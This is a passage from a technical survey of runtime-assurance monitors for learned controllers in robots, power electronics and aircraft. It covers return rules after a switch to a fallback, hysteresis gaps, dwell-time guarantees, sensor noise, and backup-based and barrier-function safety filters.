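The fallback must also be able to reach the return distance, and a fallback that only brakes may never reach it. This rover's fallback brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives that way. If the rover gets too close to another obstacle, the fallback starts again with braking. Once the rover is 0.81 metres from every obstacle, the monitor hands control back. The fallback is still simple because it doesn't use any information about the target, but the return rule makes it more complicated than one that only brakes.

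### A margin measured on a barrier function

A rover's danger is easy to express in metres, but the safety of a power network depends on many voltages and currents together. Damare and colleagues therefore measure the margin on a barrier function h, which reduces the whole state to one number. The function is negative in unsafe states, and once it is positive, the fallback keeps it positive. In their example, the learned controller and the fallback regulate the voltage from solar panels, and this voltage has to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The control period η is 3.2 milliseconds. The barrier functions are polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, so the monitor can evaluate them quickly.

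The forward-switch condition has two parts. The monitor predicts the value of h one period ahead from its current value and its rates of change, using a Taylor expansion:

h + η·ḣ + (η²/2)·ḧ + …

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and ḧ is the rate of change of ḣ. The monitor subtracts an upper bound on the prediction error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. The second part is the test described earlier, which moves the operating limits inwards by one period of motion.

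The reverse-switch condition stretches both parts to m periods, where m is greater than 1. It requires

h(x) ≥ m·η·|ḣ(x)|

and

x_lb + m·μ_dec < x < x_ub − m·μ_inc.

To derive the first inequality, suppose that h falls at a constant rate |ḣ|. It then loses η·|ḣ| in each period and reaches zero after h/(η·|ḣ|) periods. Requiring this number to be at least m and multiplying both sides by η·|ḣ| gives the inequality. For example, if h is 10 and changes by 2 per period, it could fall for five periods before reaching zero, so the state qualifies for m = 4 but not for m = 6.

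In the second inequality, x_lb and x_ub are the lower and upper operating limits. The terms μ_dec and μ_inc are the most that each variable can fall or rise in one period, in any permitted state and under any command. If a voltage could change by at most 1 volt per period, m = 4 would move each of its limits inwards by 4 volts. Both inequalities must hold. The paper's text calls the rule a disjunction, which would require only one of them, but the formula joins them with "and", and the rule makes sense only that way.

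The second inequality guarantees that the variables will not reach the original limits within m periods, whatever the learned controller does. The first gives only an estimate, because it extrapolates from the current rate of change, which is about to shift. Damare and colleagues call their approach heuristic and justify it by arguing that the return rule does not affect safety.

The formula for the return contains no command, so ḣ is most naturally read as the rate under the fallback, which is still in control when the monitor makes the test. The fallback is usually raising h at that moment. By taking the absolute value, the rule uses the speed of this recovery as a guess at how fast the learned controller might lower h again. On the straight track, the fallback raises h by 5 cm per step and the learned controller lowers it by 8 cm. With m = 5, the rule would therefore return control at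 27 cm, and the learned controller would get three steps instead of five.

The guess is worst when the fallback has stopped moving the system. If h settles at a small positive value, its rate is zero, and the first inequality holds for every m. The rate can also be close to zero soon after a forward switch, because the system's momentum may keep h falling for a few periods before it starts to rise. If the monitor makes its test at the turning point, the first inequality holds when h is at its lowest, and only the shrunken operating limits can prevent an early return.

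Damare and colleagues mention a stricter version that guarantees m steps by replacing the current rate with the highest rate anywhere in the permitted region. If h can never fall faster than M per second, it loses at most m·η·M in m periods, so it stays nonnegative for that long if it starts at m·η·M or higher. To rule out a forward switch completely, h should start above m·η·M by more than twice the error bound, because the forward check subtracts that bound from a prediction that may already be too low by the same amount. They did not adopt the stricter version, because it might keep the fallback active for longer than they wanted.

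### The worst rate now and the worst rate anywhere

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a compromise between the current rate and the highest rate anywhere. They study groups of robots in which each robot has its own monitor. The monitor finds the commands that would make h fall fastest in the current state and multiplies the resulting rate of fall by the control period. The product, λ, is the most h could lose in one step at that rate. The monitor makes the forward switch when h is below λ and the reverse switch when h is above m·λ.

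This rule corrects the heuristic's main fault, which was that the danger looked small once the fallback had stopped the robot. The rule excludes a forward switch for at least m steps only if λ does not grow during those steps. Mehmood and colleagues state the guarantee without this condition, but λ does grow in their own flocking example.

In that example, two robots must stay at least 2 metres apart (taking the paper's numbers in metres and seconds), and each can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The barrier function for the pair is

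h = √(20·g) − c,

where g is the gap beyond the required 2 metres and c is the speed at which the robots are approaching each other. The square root is the highest approach speed from which they could still stop in time, so h is the speed they have to spare.

Suppose both robots are at rest with a gap of 0.81 metres, which gives h = 4.02. If they accelerate towards each other, the approach speed rises by 1 m/s in each step of 0.1 seconds, so λ is 1. With m = 4, the return threshold is 4, and the monitors return control to the learned controllers. Both controllers then accelerate the robots straight at each other. After two steps, the approach speed is 2 m/s, the gap has shrunk to 0.61 metres, and h is 1.49. λ has risen to 1.57 because the robots are now also closing the gap. The forward-switch condition therefore holds after two steps instead of four.

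Using the highest rate over all recoverable states, 2 per step, repairs the rule. The threshold for four steps is then h ≥ 8, and two robots at rest need a gap of 3.2 metres, or a total separation of 5.2 metres, to meet it. But these robots detect each other only within 4 metres. A robot at rest therefore could not return to its learned controller while it detected another robot at rest, so the repaired rule is useless for a flock that is supposed to stay together.

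The gap these two robots need lies between the two answers. If they start from rest and accelerate straight at each other, a gap of about 1.5 metres is enough to keep the forward-switch condition false at the first four checks. To find this number, the monitor has to follow the worst case step by step instead of multiplying one rate by m. This takes more computation, but it gives a guarantee with a smaller gap than the repaired rule requires.

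### SOTER's safer region

Desai and colleagues use this worst-case approach in SOTER, where control returns once the robot is in the "safer" region. This region lies inside a larger safe region, where the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely. Two requirements on the safer region determine how the return works.

The first requirement is that, after the return, a robot starting anywhere in the safer region remain in the safe region for two monitor periods under any controller. The designers need to know only which commands the learned controller can physically issue, not its code or weights. They compute every state that any sequence of those commands could lead to.

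The monitor looks two periods ahead because its next check may be a full period away, and the fallback then needs time to act before the robot leaves the safe region. In the sample code for a drone, the monitor runs every 150 milliseconds and the learned controller issues a command every 10 milliseconds, so it can issue 15 commands between checks. The worst case covers two periods, or 300 milliseconds.

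This requirement prevents the system from switching straight back to the fallback, as Desai and colleagues say, but only for one monitor period. The forward-switch condition uses the same test. The monitor switches to the fallback if any controller could take the robot out of the safe region within two periods. The largest safer region that the requirement allows is therefore the set of states where the forward-switch condition does not hold. If a programmer chose this region, the monitor would have no hysteresis, and the drone could alternate between controllers every few checks.

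The same reasoning extends to a margin of several periods. Suppose that, when control returns, the system would stay in the safe region for m + 1 periods under any controller. After k periods, m + 1 − k of them are left. The forward check requires two, so it passes as long as k is at most m − 1, and the learned controller acts for at least m periods. SOTER's requirement is the case m = 1. For a drone that could cover 0.6 metres per period, ignoring the time it takes to change speed, control would return 1.2 metres from the edge of the safe region. A margin of five periods would require 3.6 metres.

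SOTER leaves this choice to the programmer. Desai and colleagues note that a larger safer region gives the learned controller more time in charge but can increase switching, because the band between the two boundaries narrows. They leave automatic selection of the best region to future work.

The second requirement is that, from every state in the safe region, the fallback must bring the robot into the safer region within a finite time and keep it there for at least one monitor period. If the robot stayed for less than one period, it could pass through the safer region between two checks, and the monitor would miss it. The requirement is there to prevent the fallback from accidentally keeping control forever, as it would on a rover that needs a reading of 2.01 metres to return control but whose sensors have a range of 2 metres, and the safety proof does not use it. The requirement also limits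 the margin, because the fallback must be more capable to reach a return boundary further inside the safe region.

### Predicting one controller or allowing for any

The return rules differ in what they assume about the learned controller. The simulation rule depends on a prediction of what this particular network will do, while the rover's rule and SOTER allow for anything a controller could do. Phan and colleagues criticize SOTER's approach as more conservative because it ignores how the learned controller behaves. Desai and colleagues had already considered a more precise analysis that would include the controller's actual behaviour, but rejected it because they wanted to treat the controller as a black box that a user can replace without repeating the proof.

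A return threshold based on the worst case can keep the learned controller from regaining control in places where it was allowed to drive before the switch. Suppose a rover 0.2 metres wide is driving along the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide, with 0.65 metres of free space on each side. This is more than the forward threshold of 0.41 metres, so the learned controller can drive at full speed. But if a forward switch occurs for any reason, the learned controller cannot regain control anywhere in the corridor, because the free space is less than the return threshold of 0.81 metres. The fallback then has to find the way out by picking directions at random. This happens because the rule does not take the rover's heading into account, so a wall beside the rover counts the same as a wall in front of it. If the return decision were instead based on a simulation of the network, a network that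 drives straight along the corridor could regain control immediately.

An unstable machine may have no state with a useful worst-case margin. With the constants that Phan and colleagues give for their pendulum, full motor voltage in one direction takes it out of the recoverable region in less than a tenth of a second, even if it starts upright and motionless. No other starting state is better, since one that is safer against a push to the left is less safe against a push to the right. No state would therefore satisfy a required worst-case margin of a tenth of a second. The simulation rule can take advantage of the fact that a reasonable network would never apply full voltage to an upright pendulum.

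A worst-case guarantee also depends on its bounds being correct. The rover's calculation assumes that obstacles stand still. If a person walks towards the rover at 1 m/s while it drives towards them at full speed, the distance shrinks by 18 cm per step instead of 8, and the guaranteed five steps become two. A slope that lets the rover exceed its top speed would also weaken the guarantee. Such errors are relatively easy to find, though, because there are few bounds and an engineer can measure them.

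The simulation rule has more ways to fail, the first of which is an inaccurate model. Phan and colleagues point out that the physiological parameters used to train a pancreas controller often match the real patient poorly. If the monitor's model uses the same parameters, the simulation repeats the error and may wrongly predict that the next ten steps will be uneventful. Their model also covers only the insulin that a patient needs between meals, so it cannot predict the effect of a meal.

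The simulation also has to supply the network's inputs, which is easy when they are a cart's position and a pole's angle. For a network that steers by camera, the monitor would have to generate the images the camera will record over the next ten steps, including whatever is behind the next corner. A worst-case rule avoids this problem because it never runs the network.

Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which a slight change to the input makes their network issue an unrecoverable command, and they found a few. A simulation that feeds the network clean inputs would miss such a failure, whether it came from sensor noise or an attacker. These inputs are rare in ordinary operation, but an attacker would choose them, and the simulation would then not protect against repeated switching.

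Random disturbances make a single simulated run unreliable. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event over all possible runs, but warn that this may take a lot of computation. Repeating the simulation is simpler but gives only a statistical answer. If 100 independent runs all finish without a forward switch, the probability of a forward switch could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The monitor has some extra time to calculate because the fallback is in charge meanwhile, but the monitor has to check the current state again before acting on an old result.

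Phan and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal for drones, which uses neither kind of analysis and returns control once the learned controller's outputs have stabilized. This would prevent a network from regaining control while its commands are erratic. But a network that steadily commands full speed towards a wall also has stable outputs, so the proposal needs a margin as well.

A designer can combine the two approaches by allowing for any command over a short time and simulating the learned controller over a longer one. Phan and colleagues come close to this by allowing a return only in states where no command would trigger the forward switch. For the rover, a worst-case margin of one step gives a return distance of 0.49 metres, and a simulation of the network could cover the remaining steps. In the 1.5-metre corridor, the rover has 0.65 metres on each side, which meets the distance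 requirement, so control would return as soon as the rover stayed clear of the walls in simulation. If the simulation were wrong, the learned controller would still get one full step before the next forward switch, but protection against rapid alternation would depend on the model's accuracy.

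## When a gap between thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches

The margins in the previous section all depend on the same calculation. If two thresholds are a distance G apart, the monitor cannot switch twice in less time than the machine takes to cross that distance. Suppose the machine approaches the boundary at a speed of at most v₁ under the learned controller and moves away from it at a speed of at most v₀ under the fallback. Then every stay under the learned controller lasts at least G/v₁, and every stay under the fallback lasts at least G/v₀.

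On the straight track, the thresholds of 8 and 40 cm are 32 cm apart. The learned controller needs at least 32/8 = 4 steps to cross this gap, and the fallback needs at least 32/5 = 6.4 steps. They actually stayed in control for five and eight steps, because the monitor checks only once per step and the machine slightly overshoots each threshold before the switch.

Adding the two times gives the length of a full cycle, and inverting the sum gives the number of cycles per second:

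v₀v₁ / (G(v₀ + v₁)).

Power electronics engineers use this formula in reverse, choosing the switching frequency they want and calculating the gap from it. *Robust Switching Control of DC-DC Boost Converter for EV Charging Stations* (2022) applies this method to a voltage converter that would alternate between its two switch positions too often if it had a single threshold. The designers can recalculate the gap whenever their estimate of the operating conditions changes.

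*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) extends the argument to machines with many state variables. Its monitor reduces the state to a single score, selects one controller when the score reaches h and the other when it falls to −h, and keeps the current controller in between. The gap is 2h wide, so if the score never changes faster than M, at least 2h/M passes between switches. If h varies with the state, the guarantee holds with the smallest value of h.

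A wide enough gap therefore enforces a dwell time without a timer, so the dwell-time theory described earlier applies. For one pair of controllers that are each stable alone, Eslami and Yu calculate that switching between them is stable if the average time between switches is more than 1.3 seconds. In their simulations the limit was about 1.2 seconds. A gap slightly wider than 1.3·M would keep this pair stable.

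### A supervisor with four thresholds

A gap in distance alone doesn't account for the direction in which the learned controller would move the machine. Wintz and Sanfelice (2023), in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, add a second gap, in the rate at which the machine would approach or leave the boundary. Their monitor, which they call a supervisor, uses the barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, and r, the rate at which h would change if the learned controller were acting now. Even while the fallback is in charge, the monitor can calculate r from a model of the machine and the command that the learned controller proposes.

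Each number has two thresholds, with 0 ≤ h_out < h_back and 0 ≤ r_out < r_back. The rules are:

- Switch to the fallback when h ≤ h_out **and** r ≤ r_out.
- Return to the learned controller when h ≥ h_back **or** r ≥ r_back.

The learned controller therefore loses control only if the machine is close to the boundary and not moving away fast enough. It regains control if the machine is far from the boundary or if the learned controller would move it away quickly. All four thresholds may vary with the state, so a designer can widen the gaps where the machine moves faster.

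The machine cannot cross the boundary under these rules. At the boundary, h is zero, so the learned controller can remain in control only if it would keep h from falling. The fallback also keeps h from falling below zero, by the definition of a barrier function. Wintz and Sanfelice prove this for a monitor that checks continuously and warn that the proof does not directly apply to one that checks periodically.

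### Acting near the boundary while steering away

The first example is a machine that moves along a line and must keep its position and velocity outside a disc in the position–velocity plane. The disc has radius 1 and is centred on position 5 and velocity 0. The barrier function is h = (d² − 1)/2, where d is the distance from the disc's centre. The unverified controller, which stands in for a learned one, drives the machine to position 0 without taking the disc into account. The thresholds are 0.1 and 1 for both h and r.

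If the monitor used only h, it would switch away from the learned controller at d = 1.10 and back to it at d = 1.73. But the monitor also uses r, the rate at which the learned controller would change h, which is −5v − 2v² at velocity v. If the machine is moving towards its target at v = −0.5, r is 2, which is above r_back, so the learned controller may act even at the edge of the disc. In Wintz and Sanfelice's simulation, the first returns to the learned controller happen because h is large enough, and the return at 2.4 seconds happens because r is large enough.

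The rate test partly solves the corridor problem from the previous section, where a rover could not regain its learned controller because the walls were always too close. A controller that steers away from the nearest wall would pass the test at any distance, but one that drives parallel to the wall would fail because its rate is zero.

The test also depends on the choice of barrier function. In the disc example, r is zero whenever the velocity is zero, whatever the controller commands, because a command changes the velocity first and h only afterwards. The same happens with a rover whose barrier function is its distance to a wall minus its braking distance. If the fallback has stopped the rover near the wall, the rate test cannot detect that the learned controller's command would make it reverse. The barrier function that Mehmood and colleagues use for pairs of robots avoids this problem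 because it contains the approach speed, which starts to change as soon as the robots accelerate.

In a second example, the unverified controller is model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to choose the next commands. When each calculation finishes instantly, the machine grazes the disc without entering it. Small random delays make it enter, but with the supervisor it stays out. This evidence comes only from simulation. The theorems do not cover this case because they require a command that depends continuously on the current state, and this controller updates its command at intervals.

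### Why two separate sets are not quite enough

No state can satisfy both switching rules at once. A state that triggers the forward switch has h ≤ h_out and r ≤ r_out, so both values are below the thresholds for a return. Between switches, the machine has to cross the gap in h or the gap in r.

From this, Wintz and Sanfelice first show that if a trajectory stays within a bounded region, and the controllers and thresholds vary continuously with the state, then some positive minimum time separates all its switches. Within a bounded region, two closed sets that do not touch are a positive distance apart, and the machine's speed has an upper limit. Dividing that distance by the maximum speed gives the minimum time.

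The result guarantees a minimum time between switches for each trajectory, but it does not give one minimum for all trajectories. Wintz and Sanfelice point out that a trajectory's minimum could be shorter than the clock period of the processor that runs the monitor.

On an unbounded trajectory, there may be no minimum time between switches. One example is a machine with two variables, x and y, where x grows exponentially under either controller. The learned controller raises y at a speed of 1, and the monitor switches to the fallback when y reaches e^(−x²). The fallback lowers y at the same speed, and the monitor switches back at y = 0. The two thresholds never meet, but the gap between them shrinks as x grows, and so does the time between switches. If x starts at 1, the gap is 0.37 at first, about 0.0006 after one second and about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ after two.

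### A minimum time for every trajectory

The third theorem rules this out by requiring the gap to keep pace with the speed. Let p be any state in which the monitor would return control, and q any state in which it would switch to the fallback. Let f₀ and f₁ be the machine's velocity, in all its state variables together, under the fallback and the learned controller. If, for some τ > 0 and every such pair,

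|p − q| ≥ τ·|f₀(p)|·e^(L₀τ) and |p − q| ≥ τ·|f₁(q)|·e^(L₁τ),

then at least τ passes between any two switches.

Without the exponential factors, this is the one-dimensional rule that the gap must be at least speed times time. Speed here means the speed at the end of each stay, which is at p for the fallback and at q for the learned controller. The exponential factor allows for the possibility that the machine moved faster earlier in the stay. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the velocity can differ between two states, per unit of distance between them.

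Wintz and Sanfelice illustrate the theorem with a machine whose gap widens as it speeds up. The paper's first equation of motion seems to contain a misprint. The printed equation makes x grow exponentially, and the theorem's second condition fails once |x| exceeds about 8. If x instead grows at a constant speed of 1, the stated Lipschitz constant of 1 is correct, the conditions hold, and the time scale matches the plotted run. The following calculation uses this corrected version.

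The barrier function is h = −y, so y must not rise above zero. The learned controller lowers h at a rate of |x|, and the fallback raises it at the same rate. The monitor switches to the fallback when h ≤ 1 + |x| and returns to the learned controller when h ≥ 2 + 2|x|, so the gap between the thresholds is 1 + |x|. The rate test has no effect because this learned controller never raises h.

For τ = 0.25 seconds and L = 1, τ·e^(Lτ) = 0.25 × 1.284 = 0.321, so the shortest distance between the two switching sets must be at least 0.321 times the speed. The table shows this check for the learned controller, which has a smaller margin than the fallback. The shortest distance is usually less than the gap in h because the thresholds slope.

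| x at the forward switch | Speed, √(1 + x²) | Distance required for 0.25 s | Shortest distance to a return state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 6.43 | 9.39 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 12.84 | 18.34 |

The condition holds in every row, and it still holds for larger x because the distance and the speed grow in proportion. With a fixed gap of 1, the machine would cross from one threshold to the other in about a fortieth of a second at x = 40.

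The guarantee is conservative, since the theorem would allow τ up to 0.32 seconds here, while solving the equations of motion directly shows that switches are always at least 0.73 seconds apart. The theorem still gives a much better bound than Eslami and Yu's formula, which combines the narrowest gap anywhere with the fastest rate anywhere. For |x| up to 40, that formula cannot guarantee more than 0.025 seconds.

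L₁ is the difficult quantity for a neural network. If a small change in the state can cause a large change in the network's command, L₁ is large, and the exponential factor quickly shortens the guaranteed time. With the same gap and speeds but Lipschitz constants of 20 per second, the best guaranteed time would fall from 0.32 to about 0.08 seconds. A network that chooses from a list of separate actions, such as "left" and "right", has no finite L₁. Its r can jump instantly across the gap between r_out and r_back, so only the gap in h still protects against chattering.

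### The objection to the m-step rule

Wintz and Sanfelice present their design as an improvement on the m-step barrier rule of Damare and colleagues. They object that the older rule handles only rectangular limits, meaning a separate minimum and maximum for each variable, and that it is too conservative because it uses the most extreme rates of change anywhere in the permitted region.

The first objection is only partly fair. The operating limits in the m-step rule form a box, but the rule also tests a polynomial barrier function, whose safe region can have a curved boundary.

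The second objection is right in principle, as the example with the widening gap shows. If a designer limited |x| to 40 and used the extreme rate everywhere, a margin of 0.25 seconds would require a gap of 40 × 0.25 = 10 units of h in every state. In Wintz and Sanfelice's example, a gap of only 1 is enough at x = 0.

In the power network for which Damare and colleagues designed their rule, however, allowing for the extremes makes the monitor switch only slightly early. They tested the forward switch with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, at a voltage 0.46% below the limit. Without the monitor, the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2 steps. The margin is small partly because the control period is short, so little changes between two checks even at an extreme rate. The return rule multiplies the allowance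 for the operating limits by m, so the objection applies more strongly to it than to the forward switch.

The newer design still depends partly on worst cases. The third theorem needs Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere, and a designer has to check its two conditions for every pair of switching states. Wintz and Sanfelice give no general method for choosing the four thresholds and leave better methods to future work.

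### Noise uses up part of the gap

All these results assume that the monitor has the exact state, but sensor noise can move a reading across a narrow gap.

In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a network to steer a vehicle past an obstacle. It learned to pass on the left from one side of the centre line and on the right from the other. With position noise of magnitude 0.1, a vehicle that started on the centre line kept switching between left and right and drove into the obstacle. The researchers then trained two networks, one for each side, with overlapping regions. The vehicle keeps its current network until it leaves that network's region, and with the same noise it got past the obstacle.

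If a reading can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, two readings of the same position can differ by 2ε. The overlap must therefore be wider than 2ε, which is twice the minimum they state, the magnitude of the noise.

*A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) gives an example in which a point on a line can go to a target at −1 or at +1. A supervisor picks the policy with the higher estimated value, which near the middle is the policy for the nearer target. With noise of magnitude 0.3 that changes sign every 0.05 seconds, in step with the supervisor's decisions, points that start near zero never reach either target.

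Suppose the supervisor had a gap of 0.4, so that it changed policy only when the reading was at least 0.2 on the other side of zero. This gap is wider than ε, but the supervisor still keeps alternating. The reading for a point at zero is +0.3, so the supervisor sends the point right. After the point moves 0.05, the next reading is −0.25, so the supervisor sends it left again. With a gap above 0.6, the readings for a point at zero cannot reach either threshold, so the point keeps its direction and escapes.

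A safety monitor needs room for movement as well, because each controller tends to move the machine towards the threshold at which it loses control. If the monitor returns control at a reading that is ε too high and switches forward at one that is ε too low, the machine has really travelled only G − 2ε. To guarantee at least n control periods of length T at a top speed of v, the gap should therefore satisfy

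G ≥ 2ε + n·v·T.

Phan and colleagues' rover has a reverse-switch margin of 0.4 metres, which guarantees at least five periods between switches if there is no sensor noise. If its distance sensors could err by 5 cm either way, the same guarantee would need a margin of 0.5 metres, and 0.4 metres would guarantee only three full periods. With errors of up to 20 cm either way, 0.4 metres would guarantee no minimum time between switches.

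A constant error does not count towards ε, because it shifts both switches by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged. It can still make the forward switch happen too late, so the forward threshold needs its own allowance for error.

Many sensors have no strict maximum error, so the designer has to decide how often a false switch is acceptable. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the sensor takes ten readings per second, and the machine stands still halfway between the thresholds. A gap of 2σ then gives a false switch about every 0.6 seconds on average. The average wait rises to 74 seconds at 6σ and about 53 minutes at 8σ.

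When the thresholds apply to a barrier function h rather than a distance, the designer must first convert the sensor error into an error in h. If h changes by at most K per unit of distance, an error of ε in the state causes an error of at most K·ε in h. De Priester and Sanfelice use the same conversion for their value estimates.

The rate test needs a separate check, and it can tolerate less noise than the test on h. In the disc example, the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 for r correspond to velocities of about −0.02 and −0.22. A velocity error of 0.1 either way can cross that gap, whereas the gap in h tolerates an error of about 0.3 in the distance from the disc's centre. A designer who sized only the gap in h would therefore miss the test where noise is most likely to cause chattering.

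## Return at once, or correct the command without a full switch

The margins and timers described so far often keep the learned controller inactive in states where its next command would be safe. The argument against them is that a monitor that checks every command can let the learned controller act whenever its next command passes, so any further delay needlessly reduces performance.

Suppose a learned controller on the straight track works 20 cm from the boundary and can move up to 8 cm per step in either direction. A gust pushes the machine to 5 cm, and a momentary sensor fault makes the learned controller propose a step across the boundary. The fallback replaces that command and moves the machine to 10 cm. If control returns at once, the learned controller brings the machine back to its working position in two more steps. With a return threshold of 40 cm, the fallback stays in control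 for seven steps in total and moves the machine past its working position. The learned controller then needs three steps to bring it back, so recovery takes ten steps instead of three.

A margin hurts performance mainly for a learned controller like this one, which rarely needs the fallback, and not for the earlier controller, which always headed for the boundary.

### A tested escape plan at every step

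Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a monitor that returns control in this way. It always holds a stored plan, which is a sequence of commands that would keep the machine safe for good, such as braking to a stop and staying there. Each control period has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
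2. The fallback builds a new plan that starts with this command and continues to a safe end.
3. The monitor simulates the new plan, or computes the reachable set if the model is uncertain. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command. If only one command is left, the machine repeats it indefinitely.

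At its full speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover described earlier might have a plan of one command from the learned controller followed by five braking commands. If the next proposal would take the rover too close to an obstacle, the monitor rejects the new plan and the rover carries out the first braking command. A tenth of a second later, the learned controller may propose a turn. If the rover could still brake safely after the turn, the learned controller regains control, however close the obstacle is.

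The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. After the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is also safe, so the machine never runs out of safe commands. This holds whatever the two controllers are, so the fallback can be a neural network too. If a controller crashes or the check takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart and passed each other as if on a roundabout.

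A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the learned controller acts in every period if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The theorem covers only a learned controller that never needs overriding. If the controller sometimes does, nothing limits how often the monitor rejects one plan and accepts the next. On the straight track, with the controller that always heads for the boundary, this design would produce the same ten switches in 13 steps as the single threshold.

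### Testing a later switch to the fallback

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three related designs by the states in which each leaves the learned controller's command unchanged. Two of them, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, use a model to test a path in which the learned controller acts for a time T_S and then the fallback takes over. The path passes if it stays safe throughout and ends in a region where the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely.

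Model predictive shielding tests only one value of T_S, a single control period. The learned controller acts if the path passes. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The gatekeeper algorithm tries many values of T_S, up to a chosen horizon, and lets the learned controller act if any of them passes. It stores the longest time that passed and counts it down, so it does not have to repeat the search every period.

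Searching over later switching times helps because the fallback's manoeuvre may be impossible now but possible in a few seconds. In one of the review's simulations, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle moving in the next lane, and the fallback would change to an empty lane further over. Model predictive shielding starts unnecessary lane changes because its safety test depends on that manoeuvre. The search over later switching times shows that the car can stay in its lane and change later if necessary.

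The third design, a backup barrier filter, adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. The table shows how often each design left the command unchanged, averaged over five simulated trials.

| Design | Robot in a hallway | Car on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier filter | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

The first column makes the barrier filter look worse than it is, because even a tiny adjustment counts as an intervention, as a full switch does. But only gatekeeper reached the goal in the hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed and the fallback was to shelter in a pocket in the side wall. The other two designs retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got past this stage. They also alternated, but over seconds rather than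 single control periods.

Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, because one control period is among the switching times gatekeeper tries. Gatekeeper also accepts every state in the interior of the region where the barrier filter makes no change, but not necessarily every state on that region's edge.

None of these designs has a reverse-switch margin, so the figures measure how much a better test helps, not what is lost by waiting to switch back. The gatekeeper algorithm can still alternate between controllers, because it accepts a state even if the longest learned-control time that passes its test is a single period. A designer could prevent this by requiring that time to be at least, say, one second before a return. If the model is exact, the learned controller would then keep control for at least that second, much as under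 the simulation rule of Phan and colleagues.

The search averaged 10.9 milliseconds in the hallway, compared with 1.3 for the single test, but testing the switching times in parallel cut the search to 1.3 as well. With a short horizon or widely spaced switching times, the algorithm behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A poor fallback also limits it, and *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far the algorithm's path can fall short of the best one.

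### Intervening at the last moment

A least-restrictive filter leaves the learned controller alone for as long as any sequence of commands could still keep the machine safe. To find out, it uses a safety value V, which Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, defines for a state s by

V(s) = min { h(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Here h is the current safety margin, a is a command, and s′ is the state that results from a. V is the lowest margin on the best future path. If V is positive, the machine can stay safe forever. The filter accepts any command that leads to a state with positive V, and otherwise applies the command that maximizes V at the next state.

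Exact values of V give the largest recoverable region any fallback could have, and so the fewest interventions, but they make those interventions harsh. A car may keep accelerating towards a wall until only full braking can prevent a crash, and then the filter brakes fully. If that braking is slightly more than the car needed, V is positive again one period later and the throttle comes back on. Li mentions earlier work by Borquez and colleagues that tried to address these abrupt switches.

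Hobbs and colleagues suggest hysteresis as a simple remedy for designs that switch controllers, as well as blending the two commands as the machine approaches the boundary. They also describe a more systematic way to make the intervention gradual, using a barrier function.

### The smallest safe correction

A barrier-function filter limits how fast the barrier function h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. It solves a small optimisation problem in every control period:

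choose u to minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here u_L is the learned controller's command, u is the command the machine carries out, and ḣ is the rate of change of h under u. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, so h must not fall at the boundary but can fall quickly far inside it.

For many machines, the command enters the rate of change linearly, so ḣ = a + b·u, where a and b depend on the state. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the solution for commands without limits. If u_L satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. If it misses by an amount s, the filter uses

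u = u_L + s·b/‖b‖².

This correction is just large enough to satisfy the inequality exactly.

On the straight track, let h be the distance from the boundary in centimetres and u the movement per step, positive away from the boundary. Then ḣ = u, and with α(h) = 0.2·h the filter enforces u ≥ −0.2·h. The learned controller always outputs u = −8. At 40 cm the limit is exactly −8, so the command passes unchanged. At 20 cm the filter reduces the movement to 4 cm, at 10 cm to 2 cm, and at 5 cm to 1 cm. A hard switch would abruptly change the movement from 8 cm per step towards the boundary to 5 cm per step away from it. With the filter, the correction grows gradually from zero, and the machine slows down without turning back.

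The filter starts to act at 40 cm, whereas the hard-switching monitor did not act until 8 cm. With α(h) = 0.5·h, the filter would start at 16 cm and slow the machine more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues describe this choice between an early, gradual intervention and a late, abrupt one. In their simulation of a machine commanded to accelerate into an obstacle, the switching designs went from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filters reduced the command gradually and kept the machine slightly farther from the obstacle.

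### What the filter needs

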